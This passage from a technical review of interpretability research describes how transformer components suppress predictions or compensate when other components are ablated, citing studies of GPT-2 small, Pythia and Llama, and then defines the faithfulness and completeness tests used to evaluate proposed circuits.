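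They then wrote four prompts designed to expose the mistake. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top", and direct logit attribution attributes part of this preference to L0H2. But when the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text instead, its apparent contribution hardly changed, while the same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads the method had ranked highly. So L0H2 was not using the sentence to choose between the words.

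That experiment alone would not prove erasure, because a head that always promoted "bottom" would give the same result and could still affect the prediction. The projection ratios provide the additional evidence needed. Janiak and colleagues, who studied one head in one small model, recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, and changing the part's activation as well as calculating its direct contribution.

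Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for a related pattern in the weights of 12 larger models. Each MLP neuron in these models has two vectors of input weights and one of output weights. If x is the normalised residual stream, the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Swish, or a similar function in some models, behaves much like a ReLU but dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. If w_out points the opposite way to w_in and the gate is positive, the neuron weakens the feature it detects along w_in. Gerstner and Schütze call this depletion, and they call the opposite effect, strengthening the feature, enrichment. In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers.

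The weights suggest that neurons in the late layers of many models tend to remove what they detect, but they don't show how often these neurons are active or which components' output they reduce. The sign of a neuron's effect can also change with the input. A neuron whose gate detects something unrelated to w_in switches from depletion to enrichment when its gate is weakly negative, because Swish is then negative too.

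Oskin's measurements indicate that direct logit attribution is most likely to mislead about contributions from early layers. A contribution made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the output, while one made in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Information can survive the loss of its original direction, though. Oskin found that the first two layers move information about the input token into other directions, where later units can still use it.

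### Heads that lower the score of the right answer

The best-known cases of opposition come from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of finishing a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. The model scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of the paper's sentences, by 3.56 on average.

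They described a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer attention at the end of the sentence away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

Wang and colleagues found these heads using path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the final scores only along paths that skip other heads. For the three name movers, this sharply reduced Mary's lead. They also multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix and the output weights, which simulates what the head would copy if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared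 with under 20% for an average head.

Replacing the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead increased Mary's lead. Wang and colleagues called these heads negative name movers. They attend to the names that the name movers copy, but their weights lower those names' scores. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the name's score was among the top five 98% of the time. Someone who read only the name movers' weights would therefore get the right answer for this task but overestimate how strongly the model prefers it.

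### Copy suppression in ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one negative name mover, head 10.7 (L10H7 in the paper), by studying it on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the head does the same to the name that the name movers copy. That name happens to be correct, so the head looks like a defect when judged by IOI alone.

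Two calculations from the weights support this account:

- What the head writes: for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token's own score among the ten that fall furthest.
- Where the head attends: when the model is predicting a given token, the head's highest attention score goes to an earlier copy of that token for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the attention result might only have meant that the head attends to tokens similar to the current one. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker. Both calculations make the simplifying assumption that each position holds information about only one token. On real text, in 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that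 token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that output that lowers the same token's score. They measured how well this worked with

share explained = 1 − D_partial / D_full

where D_full is the average change in the model's predictions when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its average, and D_partial is the change when copy suppression is left intact. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head attends gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes. For the 1% of predictions on which the head matters most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

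This is unusually strong evidence about a single head, because the weights and the ablations agree across ordinary text. But it is not enough to predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or by how much. On IOI, the suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

### Late layers that oppose the likeliest token

MLP layers can have a similar effect. McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated each layer's direct effect on the model's top predicted token and found that late MLP layers often lowered the token's score. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLP layers lowered its score less.

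McGrath and colleagues describe this as erasure, but they measured the effect on only one token's score. Their result shows that the MLP layers oppose attention's effect on that score, but not whether they also remove the rest of what attention wrote. McGrath and colleagues also point out that such layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own provisional answer. A label based on the texts that activate a neuron in one of these layers could therefore be misleading.

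### Brakes in a circuit for learning from examples

Opposition can come from many heads that each have a small effect. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, then asked for the label of a new sentence.

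In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream at each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. It contains the label, and about 20 heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 reader heads compare the new sentence's class with these entries and copy the labels from those that match. Later heads turn the result into scores. Replacing the outputs of 20 reader heads with their outputs from a version of the prompt with the opposite answer produced about 60% of the full change.

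If no label has appeared twice, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt instead of copying a label. Attention proportions must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to look up still has to attend somewhere. The readers' copying weights are the same in both cases, but whether they have any effect depends on a signal that earlier heads compute from the whole prompt.

A separate set of 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lowers the score of the label that appeared most recently. The table shows how much the margin changed when the researchers replaced a set of heads with their average outputs. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

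| Heads ablated | Qwen3-4B | Random heads in Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Random heads in Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Ablating the brakes together nearly tripled Qwen's margin, but ablating any single brake changed the margin by no more than 0.13 in either model. A search that removed one head at a time would have found only weak effects. In Llama, 271 of the 288 heads tested individually changed the margin by 0.03 or less.

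Without the parts that suppress the feature, the model has a larger margin but tends to choose whichever label came last, so the larger margin does not mean that it works better. The readers give more weight to recent examples, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first and last example. Averaging over prompts in different orders hides this, because the bias helps when the last label is right and hurts when it is wrong.

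The last MLP layers also suppress the answer, in a way that favours whichever label appeared most often. They contributed −0.11 to Qwen's average margin of 0.68. Gao and Gao also ran the model with only the heads in their circuit active at the end of the prompt. With 189 heads, the margin was higher than the full model's by 0.89 nats for one kind of label and 1.26 for another, partly because many of the late heads they left out lower the margin.

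### Why training produces opposing parts

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help a model to hedge. The usual training loss rises far more for a confident mistake than it falls for extra confidence in a right answer. With only two possible tokens, raising the probability of the favourite from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.095 if the favourite is right and raises it by 2.30 if it is wrong. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the favourite is right more than 96% of the time. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, whereas most heads do the reverse. They caution that this could be a side effect of a head that developed for another reason.

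Some parts of a model may suppress a feature to correct crude copying. A word that has appeared in a text is more likely to appear again, so copying earlier words is useful for a model to learn first. Later heads could then reduce the score of a copied word where it doesn't belong. If so, copying should develop before its suppression or together with it.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested the order in which copying and suppression develop, using saved copies of Pythia, a family of language models, from different stages of training. Early on, the models did worse than chance at IOI because they gave the repeated name a higher probability than the right one. The 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even as its predictions of ordinary text steadily improved. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing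 their outputs with averages raised the right name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.80.

The head that later did most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at that point. It gave the name's second occurrence less than 1% of its attention, a share that rose to 85% after another 1,000 training steps. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model, the model's accuracy rose to 68.7%. Across three model sizes, this transplant produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in the score difference that the rest of training would bring.

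These results support the copying theory, but they don't show why copying comes first, which might depend on the training data. The comparison is also imperfect because the Pythia heads help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score, while the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the right name's score. McDougall and colleagues considered whether suppression exists to stop a model from repeating the current token, a risk when the same vectors represent inputs and outputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because they still found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate vectors.

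Freeing space is a more natural explanation for erasure. L0H2's output takes up room in a stream of 512 numbers, and removing it after layer 2 would let later parts use that room. Janiak and colleagues showed that the removal happens, but not that anything benefits from it. A direct test would be to block the six erasing heads' response to L0H2 and measure whether unrelated features in later layers became less accurate.

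There is less evidence that opposing parts develop to correct interference. In the one-layer model, other routes lower the score of "utions" after "IN", which almost cancels the effect of the harmful weight between the two. The cancelling position inputs to the line-break feature could be a correction of the same kind. But any model that predicts text well will give "utions" a low score after "IN", whether or not it has a harmful weight to offset. Saved copies of the model from earlier in training could help settle this, since a correction should grow only after the interference appears.

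Some suppression is part of how a model computes its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examined what attention layers contribute when a prompt negates a statement. When the answer without the negation was "Europe", some layers lowered the scores of words such as "Europeans" and "european". Related words were among the most suppressed in over 30% of examples, but these layers more often built up the negated answer.

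*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested individual heads in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the researchers selected five heads and gave them the outputs they would have had without the negation. This shifted the model's preference back towards the original answer by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads. For one of the five, restoring only what it took from the answer's own tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats and lowered the alternative's by 0.028. Describing such a head only as a brake on overconfidence would therefore leave out part of how the model responds to the word "not".

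## Parts that take over when another is removed

A correct description of the intact network can still give a wrong prediction about an altered one. The weight from a head to the output is good evidence that the head supplies the answer in the intact network. Whether the network could produce the answer without that head also depends on how every later part would respond to the loss. The argument's fifth premise is that this response makes no important difference. The premise fails when a network self-repairs, meaning that later parts make up for some or all of what a researcher has removed.

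### A unit and its backup

Suppose a primary unit P and a backup B each feed the output with a weight of 1. P also inhibits B, which has a bias of 1:

B = max(0, 1 − P)

output = P + B = P + max(0, 1 − P)

Take an input for which P = 1, so that B is inactive.

| Units removed | P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removed P and B one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the whole output. Removing P while holding B at 0 has a direct effect of −1 on the output. The total effect is 0 because B rises by as much as P falls.

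McGrath and colleagues contrast self-repair with erasure, where a later part adds the negative of whatever P adds. Removing P has no total effect in either case, because the output stays at 0 under erasure and at 1 under self-repair. The later part's contribution rises by 1 in both cases, from −1 to 0 under erasure and from 0 to 1 under self-repair, so only its starting value distinguishes them.

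Someone who read all the weights in this example could fill in the whole table. It would be a mistake to use the weight between P and the output alone to predict that deleting P will lower the output by 1, or to leave B out of the circuit because it is inactive.

### Two stone-throwers and one bottle

Philosophers of causation call this pattern preemption. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle instead. Her throw therefore made no difference to whether the bottle broke, even though her stone broke it.

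One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hit the bottle, and then ask again what would have happened without Suzy's throw. This time the bottle survives. Similarly, in the two-unit example, holding B at 0 while removing P gives the direct effect.

Whether to hold B fixed depends on what the researcher wants to know. An explanation of how the network reached its answer should name P, just as an explanation of why the bottle broke should name Suzy. But an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour has to let B respond, because deleting P alone will not remove it.

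### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while studying indirect object identification. When they removed the three name mover heads, other heads that do little for the task in the intact model began to copy the right name instead.

Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how much these backup name movers compensate in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). They set the outputs of selected heads to zero and recorded the right name's score minus the repeated name's. This margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model.

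| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three heads that normally do the job lowers the margin by only 11%. Removing them along with the eight backup heads lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss roughly equals the sum. About half of the margin remains after the main and backup heads are removed, so other parts of the model must support it too.

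Gong and colleagues also calculated what each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after they removed the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups account for about half of the compensation. The other half comes from heads not listed as backups, which on balance counted against the right name in the intact model. These include the negative name movers. One of them, head 10.7, was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution rose most, because it has less to suppress when the name movers are gone.

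Later parts could undo what the backups add, so a change in direct contributions doesn't prove that the backups help preserve the answer. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the response matters. The loss is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added directly, presumably because other parts compensated for the frozen backups.

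The backups start to compensate before the name movers fail completely. When the researchers weakened the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. Similarly, B, the backup in the two-unit example, rises steadily as P falls.

Ranking heads by the damage from removing them can therefore put them in the wrong order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the backups and the name movers one group at a time and replaced the group's outputs with its outputs on a different prompt. They scored the backups at 0.74 and the name movers at 0.14, but the order reversed when they held later heads at their original values.

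### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter one whose late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They ablated one whole layer at a time in the 32-layer model, replacing the layer's outputs with those it produced on 15 other prompts. They then measured the change in the score of the token that the intact model had scored highest.

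For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the preferred token's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as that contribution, because later layers that rely on the removed layer may also fail. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers also lowered the preferred token's score less than before.

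For layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly added 1 to the score would lower it by only about 0.3. The response was most predictable after ablations of attention layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. At that depth, however, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers that suppressed the token less. Attention layers played a much larger role after ablations of earlier layers. The study's most regular result is therefore about parts that suppress an answer less, and only the ablations of earlier layers give much evidence of parts that take over.

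Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it might still strengthen the effect in models that use it.

It is unclear why training would produce compensation for damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, so networks benefit from being able to work without it, but they did not test this.

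### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. These came from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

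If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they studied. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the change in score when the head was removed. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain all this.

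One mechanism they identified is the final layer normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it lowers the divisor (the stream's standard deviation) from S to S′, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no other later effects,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

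Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 has come back. It came back because all the remaining contributions grew by 2%, not because another unit took over the head's job. The original score is so much larger than the head's share that this 2% increase offsets more than a third of the loss.

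How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to stop extreme values from dominating the average.

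The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x. A few neurons often provide much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

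No reliable figure exists for the share of self-repair that such neurons explain. Rushing and Nanda considered calculating one but decided that it would depend too much on details of the experiment. Many other neurons also change slightly, and these changes largely cancel out. The important neurons also vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of backup neurons made from one set of prompts may be useless for another.

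Incomplete repair matters less to researchers who only want to know which parts belong in a circuit. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their importance. Rushing and Nanda warn that borderline parts can still be misclassified, and that compensation may be complete on a narrow set of prompts.

### Two units that look identical

Gong and colleagues proved that it can be impossible to identify backups with methods that score each unit using only its activation in the intact model, the rate at which the output changes with that activation, and the effect of ablating that unit alone. Many standard measures of importance are methods of this kind.

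The proof constructs a backup and an irrelevant unit that get the same score. Let q be 1 when the primary part of the network is present and 0 when it is absent. Let b and n be the activations of the two units, both equal to 1 in the intact network. The output is

output = q + (1 − q)b

The irrelevant unit does not appear in the formula. When q = 1, the factor (1 − q) is 0, so b has no influence either.

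| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant unit n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output per unit of activation | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when removed after the primary part | −1 | 0 |

Any score based on the first three rows must be the same for both units. The units differ only in the last row, where q = 0 and the backup supplies the whole output. This is a slight variant of the two-unit example, in which the backup is always active and a multiplication blocks its contribution.

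The result shows that such pairs can exist, not that they are common, and real backups usually have some effect even in the intact model. The eight in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 to the margin there, but scores computed on the intact model identified them poorly. Gong and colleagues measured success as the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring heads by ablating them one at a time gave 0.60, and the best of three gradient-based scores gave 0.67.

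Information outside this class can do much better, even without removing anything. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the end of the sentence to the right name, which gave 0.96. This works because researchers already know that name movers attend to that name, so it would not help with an unfamiliar behaviour. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gave 0.93 without using that knowledge, but it requires knowing which heads are the primary ones. Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, also requires this, since it measures how much more a head matters once the primary heads are removed.

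### Whether weights could identify a backup

The proof does not cover measurements of the weights. In the constructed network, the weights distinguish b from n, because b connects to the output and n does not. The two-unit example is also easy to recognise from its weights, since B promotes the same output as P and P inhibits B. A researcher could search a larger network for that pattern by looking for units that write in the same direction as a primary unit and receive a negative weight from it.

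Such a search could return false matches, because interference can produce the same pattern by chance. The weights also can't show whether the backup's other inputs would be strong enough to activate it on a real input, and the inhibition may be indirect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on retrieval heads, which bring in information from earlier in a text. Removing these heads completely made selected backup heads contribute more. But when the retrieval heads' signal was removed only from the backups' direct inputs, the backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The direct weights from retrieval heads to backups therefore would not have predicted the response to full removal.

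The most encouraging evidence for inferring function from weights comes from Wang (2026), *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. For every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang calculated how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. A standard clustering method then divided the heads into strongly connected communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads.

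Wang tested the model on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much easier the copy was to predict. Holding the five induction heads at their average outputs removed 60.8% of this advantage. Doing the same to the whole community removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The community's other 25 heads had little effect individually, so analyzing the weights had grouped the induction heads with redundant parts that tests of single heads would miss.

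However, the weights did not show which of the 25 are backups or what they back up. The same community contains two of the three name movers, and only an ablation linked the community to copying. Wang describes the map as a record of the channels the weights allow, not of the signals that pass through them on particular inputs.

Weights can also help predict how strongly a later unit will respond. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Later units tended to respond more strongly when their input weights aligned more closely with the direction in which these neurons write. The rank correlation between alignment and response was between 0.55 and 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The alignment score doesn't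 predict the exact size of the response, and it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a unit would compensate for the loss or make it worse.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten later heads in GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit. Only the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, correlated with the strength of the response, at 0.82. This makes sense if the name movers mainly influence where later heads attend. A search for backups based only on what heads copy could therefore miss the relevant connections.

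### Redundancy, released opposition or artefact

A network that compensates for an ablation may not have a mechanism for coping with damage. Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda found that the normalisation effect is a mathematical side effect, not the purposeful self-repair they had first assumed, and they suspect that other cases have similar explanations. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation scale fixed, or altering only some of the paths from a unit.

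When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of the increase in their importance, so normalisation explains little of their response. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false experiments to normalisation. Both results are compatible with the rough figure of 30% from ordinary text, because each study looked at selected units on a single task.

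Ahmad and colleagues also used a gentler intervention than deletion. They wrote pairs of statements that differ in one fact, such that one is true and the other false, and moved a neuron's activation gradually from its value on one statement towards its value on the other. If λ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the other statement's value, a later unit's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

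contribution = a + γλ

Suppose a = 1 and γ = −2. The unit contributes −1 in the intact model, so it opposes the right answer. At λ = 0, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, the unit contributes +1. The unit follows the same rule throughout, but an experimenter who saw only these two points might think that a backup had switched on.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that already existed.

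The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues counts against backups that stay off until the primary unit has almost failed, but a straight line doesn't rule out a backup. In the two-unit example, B = 1 − P for every P between 0 and 1, which is also a straight line with a negative slope, yet B opposes nothing. A unit's starting value helps distinguish a backup from released opposition. Head 10.7 starts by lowering the right name's score, so released opposition describes it well. The eight backup name movers start with a combined contribution of +0.57, so as a group they were already helping and then helped more. The true-or-false results may also not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

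*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and copy-suppression heads suppressed less, until they had almost stopped.

Whether a head appears to be a backup can depend on how the other heads are altered. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of one backup, head 10.6, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they set the three name movers to zero. Ahmad and colleagues altered two of the name movers by exchanging the names in the sentence, and in their main analysis head 10.6 showed no measurable response. This doesn't prove that the backup is an artefact, because the studies measured different effects and a second version of Ahmad and colleagues' analysis did find a response. But the claim that head 10.6 is a backup is incomplete without a description of what was done to the name movers. For an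 engineer who plans to delete a head permanently, the response to deletion is what matters, even if it is unnatural.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the redundancy is real but did not develop to cope with damage. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, and the output of the first one to act indicates to the others that the job is done. If someone removes that head, a later head does the job instead. They report that backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. On this account, "backup" describes a head's role on one task rather than a permanent function.

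Rushing and Nanda also give evidence that this account doesn't apply to every head. In their experience, other heads don't seem to make up for the loss of induction heads, perhaps because they can't easily do such a basic job. Wang's results suggest otherwise for the same model family, since GPT-2 small kept well over a third of its copying advantage after losing all five known induction heads. Rushing and Nanda call their observation anecdotal, and neither study tracked how the other 25 heads in Wang's community responded when the five were removed.

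## Experiments that search for hidden compensating parts

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking for copies of the name movers they had missed. Researchers have since developed methods that look for such parts deliberately. Each method compares the network's output in several states, and what it can detect depends on which parts the researcher removes, which keep their original values, and which are free to respond. We can check this on the two small examples, one where C limits how much A raises B and the other where a backup takes over when P is gone.

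### Faithfulness, completeness and necessity

A circuit is a claim about which parts produce a behaviour, so an obvious test is to ablate everything else. Let F be the network's average performance, such as the right name's lead over the wrong one. Researchers can measure it in four states:

| | Parts in the circuit | All other parts |
|---|---|---|
| F(model) | Intact | Intact |
| F(circuit) | Intact | Ablated |
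| F(rest) | Ablated | Intact |
| F(nothing) | Ablated | Ablated |

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(model) − F(nothing))

A perfect circuit scores 1. Wang and colleagues used the plain difference between F(model) and F(circuit). This difference was 0.46 for their 26 heads, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's margin of 3.56.

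The score depends on what counts as part of the circuit. If the circuit is a list of connections, a researcher can keep only those connections or keep every outgoing connection from any unit in the list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the second choice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A faithful circuit can still leave out a backup. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, so they also require completeness. Other researchers now use "completeness" for a different measurement, so it helps to give the two separate names.

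Matched-knockout completeness is Wang and colleagues' version. It requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after losing the same parts. For every set K of parts in the circuit, this number should be small:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Removal completeness is the version that Arora and colleagues use. It requires that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything:

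removal completeness = (F(rest) − F(nothing)) / (F(model) − F(nothing))

Despite the name, the ideal score is 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the same property as necessity, which they call "kill":

kill = (F(model) − F(rest)) / (F(model) − F(nothing))

With the same ablation, kill is simply 1 minus removal completeness.

The removal test is the matched-knockout test with K set to the whole circuit, which makes incompleteness |F(nothing) − F(rest)|. A circuit that fails the removal test therefore also fails the matched-knockout test, but a circuit can pass the removal test and fail for another choice of K. The small examples include both outcomes. The table uses zero ablation, with P = 1 in the first example and A = 3 in the second.

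| Proposed circuit | Part left out | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Removal completeness (ideal 0) | Largest incompleteness over all K (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | The backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P and the backup | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| A and C | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of completeness reveal the missing backup, but faithfulness doesn't. The opposite is true for the missing suppressor C. Without C, the target receives 6 instead of 2, so faithfulness is 3. The removal test doesn't reveal that C is missing, because C becomes inactive when A is removed. A faithfulness score above 1 is therefore useful evidence of a missing suppressor, and capping the score at 1 discards that evidence.

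If a circuit leaves out both the backups and the negative name movers, the two errors can partly offset each other. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without either. Its margin differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their complete circuit. But when they knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model kept much more of its performance than the smaller circuit did, which showed that the circuit was missing parts.

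The larger circuit passed these knockouts, but a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. So Wang and colleagues also searched greedily, adding one part at a time to K to make the mismatch as large as possible. They found sets for which the larger circuit's incompleteness was as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation. How much a low incompleteness score supports a circuit therefore depends on how thoroughly the sets were searched.

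Arora and colleagues applied the removal test, which needs no search, to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both faithfulness and removal completeness, averaged over four kinds of sentence. On this narrow task, the remaining neurons apparently did little to compensate for the circuit's removal, so circuits don't always have backups.

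Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). After removing the circuit, they checked whether the remaining network's performance on each input was still statistically related to the full model's. Any relation means that the rest of the network has kept some information about the task, even if it performs badly. Of four published circuits from trained models, only one passed, a circuit for continuing repeated text in a very small model. The circuit for indirect objects failed. A failure doesn't prove that a backup exists, since the remaining information may come from parts that were always active but were overlooked by the circuit's discoverers. A pass isn't conclusive either, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real relation.

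High necessity scores have a different weakness, which is that a researcher can get one by breaking the whole network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks:

net = kill on the target task − average kill on the other tasks

They cap the first term at 1 and replace any negative value among the other terms with 0. If removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.8 on other tasks, its net score is only 0.1.

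### Freezing later parts

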